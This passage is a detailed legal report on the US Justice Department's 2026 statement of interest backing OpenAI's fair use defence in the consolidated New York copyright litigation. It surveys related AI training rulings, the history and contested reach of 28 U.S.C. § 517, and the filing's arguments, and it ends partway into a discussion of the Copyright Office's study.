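# The Justice Department's Statement of Interest in the OpenAI Copyright Case, and How Courts Treat Such Filings

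## The lawsuit the government stepped into

*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of lawsuits before one federal judge in Manhattan. Book authors, newspapers and other publishers accuse OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest financial backer, of building AI products by copying their works without permission or payment. The companies' main defence is fair use, a rule of US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. The federal government is not a party to the case, but on 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice gave the judge the government's view in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026).

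### Who sued, and how the cases came together

Two of the best-known suits date from late 2023, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The Authors Guild, an advocacy organisation for writers, sued OpenAI in September, claiming that the company had fed authors' books into its large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December. Other writers, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued in California that year. More publishers followed, including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026).

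The plaintiffs make different complaints. The book authors object mainly to the use of their books for training. The newspapers also object to the use of their articles for training, and they allege that the companies' products give users those articles word for word or in detailed summary. Two online news outlets, Raw Story and The Intercept, did not allege infringement and sued instead under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing details such as the author and title from a work. Another suit concerned transcripts of YouTube videos.

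By early 2025 there were twelve cases, four in northern California and eight in New York. OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation to send them all to California. The panel, made up of federal judges, can assign similar suits from several districts to one judge for pretrial work. Most of the plaintiffs opposed bringing the cases together. The panel's *Transfer Order* (2025), dated 3 April, brought them together in New York instead, under Judge Sidney Stein, who already had six of the eight suits there. The judges reasoned that every case would need the same evidence about how OpenAI and Microsoft trained their models. The companies had already handed over petabytes of training data, but lawyers had taken only four depositions, with at least forty to come in the authors' class actions alone. A single judge could oversee this work once and avoid conflicting rulings.

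The cases now share a docket number, 25-md-3143, but each keeps its own plaintiffs and claims. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the infringement claims of the Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting go ahead but dismissed several of their DMCA claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk*. When OpenAI later challenged parts of the Ziff Davis suit, Judge Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) dismissed some claims, kept others, and put on hold those about models not yet part of the litigation, such as o1.

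The fair use question had to wait for summary judgment, a decision a judge can make without a trial when the two sides have no genuine dispute over the facts that matter. In March 2026 the parties asked for three more weeks, and Judge Stein agreed, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), a post on the litigation-tracking blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The parties' *Extension Letter* (2026) lists deadlines of 4 September for the motions, 9 October for the opposing briefs and 6 November for the replies. Judge Stein set no hearing date.

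The parties to a lawsuit are the people and companies suing or being sued. They file the motions and supply the evidence, and the judgment binds them. Outsiders can ask to file an amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, to inform or persuade the judge. Such briefs are common in AI copyright cases. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a California case described below, the court received six before it ruled, from law professors, publishers' associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

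### The four factors and the three stages

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work. Fair use, in section 107 of the Copyright Act, is an exception to that right, and whoever relies on it has to prove it. Judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Copying is "transformative", and leans towards fair use, when the copier has a new purpose or adds something new and does not simply replace the original. A profit motive leans the other way, though it matters less the more transformative the use is.
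2. The nature of the copied work. Novels and films get stronger protection than computer code. This factor seldom decides a case.
3. The amount copied. Taking a whole work can still be fair if the purpose calls for it.
4. The effect on the market for the work. The harm that counts is substitution, where people take the copy in place of the original. A savage parody that kills demand for a song does no harm in this sense. Judges may also weigh the public benefits of the copying.

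Courts have no formula for weighing the four fair use factors. The Supreme Court called market effect "undoubtedly the single most important" factor in 1985, then stressed the importance of purpose in 1994. Much of the copyright fight over AI is about which of these two factors should carry more weight and what counts as market harm.

Which act of copying a judge is looking at also matters. In his April 2025 opinion, which the US Department of Justice quoted in its filing, Judge Stein described three stages in building and running an LLM. At the acquisition stage, the developer collects and stores a vast amount of text. At the training stage, it feeds that text through the model. The parties told the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation that this means storing encoded copies of the works, passing them through the model repeatedly with some words hidden, and adjusting the model's internal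 numbers until its guesses come closer to the missing words. At the output stage, the finished model answers its users.

The Supreme Court has held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a judge could find that a company broke the law when it downloaded a pirated novel, acted lawfully when it trained a model on the text, and broke the law again when its chatbot recited a chapter. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes a dispute over outputs in the book authors' case. The authors allege that ChatGPT, when prompted, produces accurate summaries of their books and outlines for sequels. OpenAI replied that these are no closer to the originals than some summaries of news articles that Judge Stein had already found too dissimilar to infringe. This dispute doesn't settle whether the training was lawful, and the government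 chose to address the training.

### Two rulings from California

Two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco ruled for AI companies on LLM training within two days of each other in June 2025, but they disagreed on most other issues.

The earlier case was *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought against the maker of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, torn off their bindings and scanned them. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, Judge William Alsup ruled on these acts separately. Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, reproduces the judge's summary: training was "exceedingly transformative" and fair, scanning the purchased books was fair, and keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not. Anthropic had kept pirated books even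 after deciding never to train on them again, which weighed against the library. The plaintiffs had also warned of an explosion of competing books. Judge Alsup compared this to the result of teaching schoolchildren to write well, and said copyright law is not concerned with that kind of competition.

He sent the dispute over the pirated library to trial, but Anthropic settled before the trial began. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) reports that the company settled with a class of authors for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. The settlement concerned piracy and left the training ruling standing, and no appeals court has reviewed that ruling.

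*Kadrey v. Meta* had thirteen plaintiffs, including Silverman. Meta first tried to license books for its Llama models, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. It then took the books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free downloads whether or not the works are under copyright. In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vincent Chhabria of the Northern District of California agreed with Judge Alsup that training an LLM is highly transformative. He then considered three ways it might still harm the market for the plaintiffs' books.

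Llama could not harm the market for the books by repeating them to its users, since even prompts designed to extract the text got no more than about fifty words and punctuation marks. Judge Chhabria rejected as circular the argument that the authors might lose fees for licensing their books as training data. Any copier who does not pay deprives the owner of a fee, so counting that loss would decide the market factor in the owner's favor in every case.

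The remaining theory, market dilution, interested him far more. An LLM can produce an enormous number of new books at very little cost, none of which need resemble a book in the training data closely enough to infringe. But a reader who buys a machine-written romance novel is probably buying it instead of one by a human author, and enough such sales would weaken the incentive to write. He expected the effect to vary. Agatha Christie would keep her readers, but the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. He also thought that a model able to report current events accurately "might be expected to greatly harm the print news market", a remark the Times could obviously use. He thought copyright owners would often win cases like this because of market dilution.

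The dilution argument did not win this case. The plaintiffs had left it out of their complaint and their own motion, and they offered no evidence that Llama could write books that would compete with theirs, or that training on copyrighted books made it better at doing so. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on their sales. Judge Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but said the ruling covered only thirteen plaintiffs who "made the wrong arguments" and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

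Judge Chhabria's discussion of dilution is dicta, meaning that it went beyond what the result required, so no other judge has to follow it. It is still useful to later plaintiffs, and Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* calls it a roadmap. Judge Chhabria also criticised Judge Alsup by name, saying that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless competing works. The two judges also disagreed about how to treat the acquisition of the books. Judge Alsup assessed the pirated library as a separate use, whereas Judge Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by the training they served and found them fair.

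### What bound Judge Stein by September 2026

Neither California ruling binds a judge in New York. Judge Stein must follow the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, but he may adopt other courts' reasoning if he finds it persuasive. When the government filed, no federal appeals court had decided whether training an AI model on copyrighted work is fair use.

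The case nearest to a decision was *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross, a start-up, had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in court opinions, to train a rival legal research tool that was not generative AI. A trial judge rejected its fair use defence in February 2025, and the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware and nearby states, heard the case on 11 June 2026. It affirmed the ruling four weeks after the government's filing, in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (*Opinion of the Court*, 2026). In April 2026 the same appeals court had sided with UpCodes, a company that copied technical standards, and found its use transformative. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, 2026) cautioned that applying the UpCodes ruling to AI might be harder than the companies would like.

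Judge Stein had more to draw on in the Second Circuit's own law, though none of it concerned AI training. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the court held that it was fair use for Google to scan whole books, make them searchable and show users snippets of the text. That is good precedent for copying entire works to build a new tool. Judge Chhabria, however, thought the case was a poor comparison for LLMs, because a search index works just as well on books full of gibberish, while an LLM needs good writing to learn from.

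The Second Circuit's most recent guidance was *Romanova v. Amilus*, decided in May 2025 and written by Judge Pierre Leval, who also wrote the Google opinion. Dunning and Bepko read a footnote in the decision as a return to the classic kind of market harm, in which the copier puts the author's protected expression in front of the public. Under that reading, dilution would not count. But Judge Chhabria cited the same footnote for a broader test of whether the copying is likely to substitute for the original and so undermine the incentive to create. Judge Stein could adopt either reading without contradicting the Second Circuit.

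On 1 September 2026, three days before the summary judgment motions were due, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's position that training is fair use. The filing does not bind the parties or Judge Stein. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes it as having "advisory rather than legal weight". This report examines how unusual it is for the government to take a side in a private copyright suit before the trial judge has ruled, and how much its view counts when it does.

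## How section 517 lets the government speak in a private lawsuit

The Justice Department says it did not need permission to file its statement of interest with Judge Stein. It relies on section 517 of title 28 of the US Code, a single sentence whose wording has hardly changed since 1870. Judges usually accept briefs the department files under section 517, but they disagree about whether it gives the department a right to file them.

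### The text and where it came from

Section 517 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code allows the Attorney General to send the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, "or any officer of the Department of Justice" to any state or federal district. That officer can "attend to the interests of the United States" in a suit pending in federal or state court, or attend to any other federal interest. The suit can be between private parties and can concern any subject.

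Congress did not define "interests" in section 517, set a deadline or tell judges what to do when an officer appears in a case. The words "brief" and "statement of interest" are not in the text. The neighbouring sections are about how the department runs its own work: section 516 reserves the government's litigation to the department's lawyers, section 518 covers who argues in which court, and section 519 makes the Attorney General responsible for supervising the litigation. They support a narrow reading, in which section 517 settles which lawyer the Attorney General may send and each court's own rules settle what that lawyer may file, but most judges have read the section more broadly.

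In *The Dark Side of Antitrust Statements of Interest* (2024), law professor Bartholomew traces section 517 to section 35 of the Judiciary Act of 1789, which created the office of Attorney General and gave its holder the job of advising on questions of law. Congress added the present sentence in 1870, when it set up the Justice Department and let the Attorney General send the department's officers around the country. It has since moved the sentence between compilations, most recently into title 28 in 1966, without changing its substance. Bartholomew found no definition of "interest" in the bills or the House reports.

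Government lawyers appeared in lawsuits between other parties well before 1870. In *Calhoun County v. Roberts* (1943), the Fifth Circuit described two Supreme Court examples. In *The Schooner Exchange*, an 1812 case that touched on foreign relations, a US Attorney appeared and largely ran the defence. In an 1854 boundary dispute between Florida and Georgia, the Attorney General introduced evidence and examined witnesses, although the United States never became a party. In both cases the government was protecting its own foreign relations or land, which are much more tangible interests than how a court reads the Copyright Act.

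### From choosing a case to the judge's desk

The department decides for itself which cases to enter and has published no guidelines for doing so, according to Zapana's *The Statement of Interest as a Tool in Federal Civil Rights Enforcement* (2017). Its statements often surprise the parties. Zapana found one filed less than two weeks after the complaint and another filed about eight years into the suit. Occasionally a judge has asked for the government's view, as in some of the early antitrust cases that Bartholomew studied.

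The choice is very hard to challenge in court. Lawyers cite the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Falkowski v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1986) for this point. Falkowski, a federal employee, asked the department for a lawyer, and it refused. The judges held that they could not review the refusal because Congress had given the Attorney General no guidance beyond the words of section 517, and neither regulations nor the department's own practice supplied a standard for judging the decision. They left open what would happen if a refusal violated someone's constitutional rights.

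Under *Falkowski*'s reasoning, a judge should not second-guess the Attorney General's decision to send a lawyer. But the case did not involve a statement of interest, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether a judge must accept what the lawyer files.

A statement of interest needs less internal approval than a brief on appeal. Federal regulations require the Solicitor General to approve every amicus brief that the government files in an appeals court or the Supreme Court, but Zapana found no such requirement for trial courts. The Justice Department's statement in the OpenAI case ends with three names: Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General; Brett Shumate, who heads the Civil Division; and Michael Weisbuch, the senior counsel who signed it. The absence of the Solicitor General's name doesn't mean that the Solicitor General disagreed or wasn't consulted, but the names listed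 are no evidence that the Solicitor General's office would defend the same position on appeal.

The department must name a federal interest, but judges have generally required little to establish one. In *Brawer v. Horowitz* (1976), the Third Circuit accepted that the government has a legitimate role in matters that "affect the public at large" and that are "entrusted to the care of the nation". Erwin Griswold, writing as Solicitor General in 1969, took "interests" to mean the country's long-range interests and not just its money or its success in a particular case.

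In its OpenAI filing, the department cited interests in a strong domestic AI industry, national security, and the proper interpretation of federal law, including the Copyright Act. The last of these would justify a statement in almost any federal case. Zapana thought such looser interests were a real departure from the older practice, though he mostly approved of the civil rights filings that cited them.

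Next, the department files the statement. It cited *Gil v. Winn Dixie Stores, Inc.* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, to support the view that it needs no permission and faces no deadline. Juan Carlos Gil, who is legally blind, had sued a supermarket chain because its website did not work with his screen-reading software. The company asked for judgment, arguing that disability law does not cover websites. After both sides had finished their briefs, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, and the company asked Judge Scola to strike it as late and unauthorised.

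The judge refused the company's request because section 517 "contains no time limitation and does not require the Court's leave". He added that judges had generally denied such requests. He then ruled against the company on its main motion too.

Government lawyers have quoted that line ever since, but the reasoning behind it is thin. Judge Scola dealt with the point in one paragraph and took the argument from the government's own brief. Section 517 sets no deadline and doesn't require the government to get permission, but it also doesn't require judges to accept a filing, so its omissions can support either side. The department doesn't always rely on the right it claims, and in several of the cases below it first asked the court for permission to file.

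Section 517 does not provide for a reply either. The parties can ask for one, as the plaintiff did in *Creedle v. Gimenez et al* (2017), another case in southern Florida, where the court followed *Gil*. They can also simply file a response. When the department filed a statement on the remedy in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) antitrust case against the chip maker Qualcomm, the FTC told the judge that it had neither requested the statement nor taken part in it. In the OpenAI litigation, the timetable still allowed the plaintiffs to answer the statement in their own motions or opposing briefs.

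After that, the judge can adopt the government's argument, reject it or ignore it. Bartholomew found antitrust rulings in which the judge never mentioned the department's statement. A judge can also deny the department's request to argue orally, as one in Pennsylvania did in a private suit against the medical testing company LabCorp. The department can't appeal the result, because only a party can do that.

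### Other ways into the case

The government could have tried to become a party by intervening, which requires a timely motion. To intervene as of right, an applicant must also show that the case could harm an interest of its own that the existing parties do not adequately protect. A judge may admit others whose claims or defences share a question of law or fact with the case. An intervenor gains all the rights of a party, including the right to appeal, but is bound by the judgment. Zapana describes a range of options in which intervention takes the most resources and a statement of interest, suited to cases in which the government has less at stake, takes the fewest.

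Under 28 U.S.C. § 2403, if someone challenges the constitutionality of an act of Congress in a case with no federal party, the court must notify the Attorney General and let the United States intervene to defend the law. OpenAI's fair use defence raises no such challenge, because it depends on how to apply the Copyright Act.

By custom, the Supreme Court sometimes invites the Solicitor General to give the government's view of a case between other parties, usually while the justices are deciding whether to hear it.

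| Tool | Leave needed? | Solicitor General approval? | Party rights? | Right to appeal? | Bound by the judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of interest in a trial court | No, under *Gil*, but some judges disagree | Not required | None | No | No |
| Government amicus brief on appeal | No | Required | None | No | No |
| Ordinary intervention | Yes, by timely motion | Required in appeals courts | Full | Yes, if the ruling harms the government's own interests | Yes |
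| Intervention under section 2403 | The court must allow it | Required | As far as the constitutional question needs | Yes, on that question | Yes, on that question |
| Brief the Supreme Court invites | No, the Court has asked | The Solicitor General writes it | None | No higher court | No |

On appeal, private groups need the court's permission or the parties' consent to file an amicus brief, but the federal government does not. No national rule covers amicus briefs in trial courts, where each judge decides what to accept.

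Scholars disagree about whether a statement of interest is different from an amicus brief. Zapana treats it as an amicus brief filed in a trial court. He points out that the department has used half a dozen names for these filings, including "amicus brief" and "suggestion of interest", and has never publicly explained why it picks one over another. Bartholomew treats the statement as a distinct kind of filing with fewer requirements. She notes that the department can file one without the Solicitor General's approval and without showing that the brief is desirable and relevant, which the appellate rules require of an ordinary amicus.

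Her comparison works for briefs on appeal. It works less well in a trial court, where a statement of interest closely resembles the six amicus briefs that Judge Chhabria received in *Kadrey*. Those briefs also came from outside the case, and he was free to disregard their arguments. The label matters mostly when somebody objects to the filing, because judges may refuse an amicus brief. If section 517 gives the department a right to file, they have to accept the statement but can still reject its argument.

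### The refusals

Judges have only occasionally refused the government, and two of the cases in Bartholomew's account of the "interest" requirement did not involve a trial brief. *Calhoun County v. Roberts* was about who should pay an engineering fee for a Florida bridge. The federal government had originally bought the bonds that financed the bridge, and its lawyer appeared in the trial court to protect the money left in the construction fund. When the Fifth Circuit reopened the question of whether that money could be used for the fee, the lawyer asked for a rehearing.

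The judges welcomed "any assistance to a correct decision", but they held that a government lawyer's role is to protect a federal interest and "not to aid or assist either litigant". The government had by then sold its bonds and no longer had a "real interest" in the fund, so they denied the motion. Bartholomew reports that the court let the United States intervene, but in the opinion the government's lawyer appears without making the United States a party.

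The Times could object that the filing plainly helps OpenAI and quote the line about not assisting either litigant. That argument probably wouldn't succeed, because almost every statement of interest helps one side, and the problem in *Calhoun County* was that the government had no interest left to protect.

The other case, *Cavanaugh v. Saul* (Robinson, 2005), concerned a deposition. Members of the federal employees' retirement plan had sued its managers and wanted to question Matthew Schlapp, a former White House official. The US Attorney in Washington insisted on taking part in case privileged information came up, though he admitted that he did not expect Schlapp to have much of it. Magistrate Judge Deborah Robinson refused to let him take part because he had made only a "conclusory assertion of an interest" and had not identified what he was protecting. Her ruling suggests that a judge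 need not accept an unexplained claim of federal interest, but it is a weak precedent against a brief that spends several pages explaining one.

Judge Steven Merryday of the federal court in Tampa went much further in *Ruckh v. CMC II, LLC et al* (2017). Angela Ruckh sued nursing-home companies under the False Claims Act, which lets a private whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. The government declined to take over her case. It asked to file a statement of interest supporting her five years later, when she had won almost $348 million and the defendants were trying to overturn the result.

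Judge Merryday said no, describing the statement of interest as "a euphemism for an advocate's brief". He called section 517 "an organizational statute", which lets the Attorney General deploy a subordinate but gives nobody a right to submit argument. He reasoned that when Congress wants the government to be able to join a case, it says so clearly, as it did in section 2403. He was also unimpressed by the department's claimed interests in the development and correct application of the law, because the government has those interests in every case and Ruckh's own lawyers were able to explain the law.

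This is the best argument against the practice in any of the refusals, and it fits the statute's text and setting better than *Gil* does. But few judges have acted on it, and part of the ruling depended on the False Claims Act, which has its own rules about the government's role and no bearing on copyright.

Even Judge Merryday's court has not consistently followed him. A 2019 ruling there repeated his reading of section 517, and healthcare companies cited both decisions to object to a government filing in their *Provider Defendants Response re Motion for Leave to File Statement of Interest* (2022). Judge Kathryn Mizelle let the government file anyway four days later. Her *Order on Motion for Leave to File Statement of Interest* (2022) is two sentences long and does not discuss the objection.

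Delay has been a more practical reason for refusal. In *LSP Transmission Holdings, LLC v. Lange* (2018), a company went to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to challenge a state law that gave existing owners of power lines the first chance to build new lines connecting to their own. The department's Antitrust Division filed its *Statement of Interest on Behalf of the United States of America* (2018) while motions to dismiss were pending. The judge declined to consider it because of the division's "unjustified delay" and because all the other parties had finished their briefing. Briefing was also over in *Gil*, but the judge let the statement in, so the outcome appears to depend largely on how much delay the judge will accept.

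*Deslandes v. McDonald's* was messier because the department was trying to correct an earlier statement. A former manager had sued over a rule that stopped McDonald's restaurants from hiring one another's workers. In its defence, McDonald's cited a statement of interest that the department had filed in a similar case in 2019. In its *United States' Motion for Leave to File Statement of Interest*, the department told the court in February 2022 that the old statement did not "fully and accurately reflect" the government's current views and asked to file a new one by late March. McDonald's (2022) objected that this was too late and would drag out the case. The government cited *Gil* in its *Reply in Support of United States' Motion for Leave to File Statement* (2022).

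Judge Jorge Alonso turned it down. The *Notification of Docket Entry* (2022) from the Northern District of Illinois records only that he gave his reasons aloud at the hearing. According to the law firm Troutman (2022), he wanted to avoid more delay and was concerned about the separation of powers, the constitutional division of work between the courts and the executive. Wood (2022), in *Ill. Judge Won't Hear From DOJ In McDonald's No-Poach Fight*, also reported the separation-of-powers concern. The lack of a written opinion gives other judges little to build on, but if they took that concern seriously, it could threaten most statements of interest, since nearly all of them consist of the executive telling a judge what the law means.

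### Getting a statement struck

An opponent's best argument against a statement of interest is usually that it was filed too late. Bartholomew found that judges generally reject only untimely statements, and that making litigation longer or more expensive is not enough reason to strike one. The lateness argument would be weak in the OpenAI case because the government filed before summary judgment briefing began.

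A challenge to the government's interest seems only slightly more likely to succeed. Judge Merryday's criticism would apply to the department's claimed interest in interpreting copyright law correctly, but it would be harder to apply to national security or the health of the AI industry, interests that OpenAI's lawyers do not represent. A judge might doubt that these have much to do with fair use, but that would justify giving the argument little weight, not removing it from the file.

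The usual procedure for striking material, Rule 12(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, is also a poor fit because it applies to pleadings, such as complaints and answers, and a statement of interest is not a pleading. Judges dislike motions to strike in any case. In *Alvey v. Gualtieri*, a disability case, the judge relied on earlier rulings that such a motion should succeed only if the material has no possible relation to the dispute, and let the statement stand because it discussed the disability law at issue. A brief about fair use in a fair use case would easily pass the same test.

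The remaining argument is that section 517 creates no right to file. Neither the refusals nor *Gil* binds Judge Stein, so he could agree with Judge Merryday. Even then, he would have discretion to accept the document as an ordinary amicus brief, and little reason to refuse it because it arrived so early.

Winning such a motion may not achieve much, because the government needs no permission to file on appeal. After the refusal in Minnesota, the Department of Justice filed an amicus brief in the appeal, arguing that the trial judge's constitutional analysis contained errors. After the refusal in *Deslandes*, the Department and the FTC filed the *Brief for the United States of America and the Federal Trade Commission* (2022), which supported neither side. The publishers and authors suing OpenAI would probably do better to answer the government's argument than to try to keep it out.

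## What the September 2026 filing argues

In the first four pages of its nineteen-page filing, the US Department of Justice explained why the government cares about the case. The rest is a brief on fair use. For simplicity, the department discussed only the New York Times and OpenAI, but it added in a footnote that its reasoning applies in much the same way to the other parties, including the book authors.

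### The federal interests

The department started with American leadership in AI and cited two of President Trump's executive orders. The first, from January 2025, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The second, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dates from 2 June and is mostly about cybersecurity. It directs agencies to strengthen the defences of government computer systems and to design a voluntary scheme for examining powerful models before their release. It does not mention copyright, though it includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The orders show that the administration wants a strong AI industry, but they do not help a judge interpret the Copyright Act.

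The department quoted a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. It argued that any legal rule making AI much harder to develop in the United States helps foreign adversaries who face no such rule. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the department is right about the law but finds its national security argument weak. He writes in *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) that the case for fair use does not depend on it.

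Masnick thinks far better of the argument about competition. The department wrote that if developers had to buy licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford to train LLMs, and the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies with big archives. Small publishers could instead use LLMs to compete with those media companies, for example by generating a picture for an article without paying a photographer. A photographer might reply that this is just the kind of lost sale that worries authors. The department did not estimate what licences would cost or name any developer they would shut out. But a fair use ruling would also help OpenAI's smaller rivals, as Brandon Butler, who heads a coalition of libraries and public interest groups, pointed out in NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path*.

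The department also claimed an interest in the correct reading of copyright law, relying on the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March. It quoted the framework as saying that training AI models on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". The White House had written that "the Administration believes" this. The department left out the rest of the sentence, in which the White House acknowledged that there are arguments to the contrary and said it therefore supported letting the courts resolve the issue.

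The filing does not contradict the framework, because an administration can leave a decision to the courts and still tell a court what it thinks. But the shortened quotation makes the belief stated in March look more like a settled position than it was. The White House also recommended that Congress consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without risking antitrust liability, but it did not want Congress to decide when anyone needs a licence.

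### Training as a use of its own

The department's legal argument rests on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol's foundation had licensed to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that judges must examine the specific use the copyright owner challenges. The department added older examples. Recording a television programme to watch at home is fair use, but selling the recording might not be. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Second Circuit separately assessed Google's search function, its snippets and the digital copies it gave to libraries, and approved all three.

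The department concluded that training a model is a separate use from anything the finished model produces. If ChatGPT reproduces a Times article, the Times may have a claim over that output, but in the department's view the output has no bearing on whether the training was fair use. Most of the rest of the filing's argument depends on this distinction, because the public sees nothing from training alone.

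On the first fair use factor, the department repeated Judge Alsup's description of training as "spectacularly" transformative. It argued that copying newspaper articles so that a model can learn patterns of vocabulary, syntax and knowledge serves an entirely different purpose from the articles themselves, which exist to inform or entertain readers. It also quoted Judge Chhabria, who had agreed on this factor.

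The filing's other main authority was *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the government had opposed Google's fair use defence. Google had copied code from the Java programming language so that programmers who already knew Java could write apps for its Android phones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was fair use, even though Google had copied the code exactly, because the copying helped programmers create new things. The department argued that if Google's copying was transformative, copying a text to train an LLM must be too.

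The filing addresses the remaining issues briefly. It argues that OpenAI's profits hardly matter because most news reporting and criticism is also commercial, and that copying whole articles is acceptable because the third fair use factor depends on how much of the text the public gets to see.

### Market harm and public benefit

For the fourth factor, market effect, the department again relied on *Authors Guild v. Google*, which Judge Stein must follow. In that case, the Second Circuit accepted that a fair use may reduce an author's sales. Market harm counts when the copying puts enough of the author's expression before the public to serve as a significant substitute for the original. The department argued that training puts nothing before the public.

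The department's second argument applies even if outputs do count. An AI-written article may take readers away from the Times, but it said copyright law recognises no harm unless the new article is substantially similar to the protected parts of an old one. Works in the same genre compete all the time, and nobody owns a genre. The department took this point from a 2026 essay by Edward Lee, the law professor who runs ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lee goes further in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Dilution Based on Wholly Non-Infringing Expression Is Unconstitutional* (2026), where he argues that a rule against dilution would violate the Constitution's copyright clause and the First Amendment. The department did not take up that claim, though it mentioned "applicable constitutional constraints" in passing.

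The department was arguing against Judge Chhabria's discussion of market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and it called his application of the fourth factor "deeply flawed". It objected that he had merged training and outputs into one continuous use and then treated any competition within a genre as substitution. It also noted that the plaintiffs had barely raised the theory and that, by his own account, it had never made a difference in a case before. The issue matters beyond the OpenAI litigation because dilution is central to two recent lawsuits by book publishers against Google and Meta, according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026).

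Dilution is hard to prove for news. Copyright does not protect facts, so a model that describes the same events in different words may draw readers away from the Times without taking anything the Times owns. Novelists have a stronger dilution claim because they sell invention and style, although copyright doesn't protect style as such either.

The department added that rewriting copyright for a new technology is a policy question for elected representatives. But the White House has asked Congress not to do anything that would affect how courts rule on training. If Judge Stein left dilution to Congress while Congress left training to the courts, neither would address authors' complaint about dilution for now. The White House did suggest that Congress keep watching the cases and consider later whether creators need more protection.

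Finally, the department weighed the public benefits of training, as the Supreme Court had done for Google's copying in *Google v. Oracle*. It said that LLMs help people write stories, compose songs and draft film scripts, and that they helped Andy Masley, a writer who has taught physics, challenge the Times's coverage of how much water data centres use. It also said that writers at the Times use LLMs, citing an article whose headline described a "stern warning" from the paper to its freelancers about AI.

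The department also suggested that security officials could use LLMs to analyse facts reported in the Times. That benefit is harder to fit into the fourth factor, because the Supreme Court had asked whether the benefits relate to copyright's concern for creative expression. The department concluded that the benefits far outweigh any competitive harm, but it did not quantify either.

### What the department left open

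The department accepted that an output might not be transformative if an LLM reconstructs a copyrighted work and passes it on. It wanted courts to judge such outputs case by case. It also tried to limit what a plaintiff could win, writing in a footnote that a "tiny sliver" of reconstructed text could not justify a remedy that threatens training as a whole.

The department took no position on how OpenAI acquired its texts. It described collection as a separate stage that might raise separate legal questions, so Judge Stein could accept its entire argument about training and still rule, as Judge Alsup did, that a company may not keep a library of pirated books. The department also denied that the government had authorised any of the copying or benefited from it. Under section 1498 of title 28, such authorisation could have made the government liable for the infringement.

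The department said it had no position on whether a licensing system covering so many works would be "financially or logistically feasible". But in the same footnote it predicted that paid licensing would hamper innovation and put American companies behind competitors in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *DOJ's copyright filing took key agencies by surprise* that Vivek Shah, chief executive of the plaintiff Ziff Davis, called the argument muddled. He has a point, because the department's warning that only the richest companies could afford licences is less convincing when it won't say whether licensing could work.

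In the last paragraph, the department made perhaps its most useful concession to the plaintiffs, agreeing that fair use depends on the specific facts and uses in each case. It objected only to broad liability that would make training generally unlawful without a licence. It offered no evidence of its own about how OpenAI trained its models or what happened to newspaper sales afterwards. If the plaintiffs have such evidence, Judge Stein could rule for them without rejecting all of the government's arguments.

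### The Copyright Office's different answer

The department had to deal with an awkward document from within the government, a long study of AI training that the Copyright Office published in May 2025. The office is part of the Library of Congress and advises on copyright law. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the study came out the day after the administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and the day before it reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, who led the office as Register of Copyrights. Perlmutter has sued over her removal.

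The U.S. Copyright Office agreed with part of what the department would later argue. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, it thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would "often be transformative". A model that can correct grammar or translate emails differs from a copy of the novel *The Big Sleep*.

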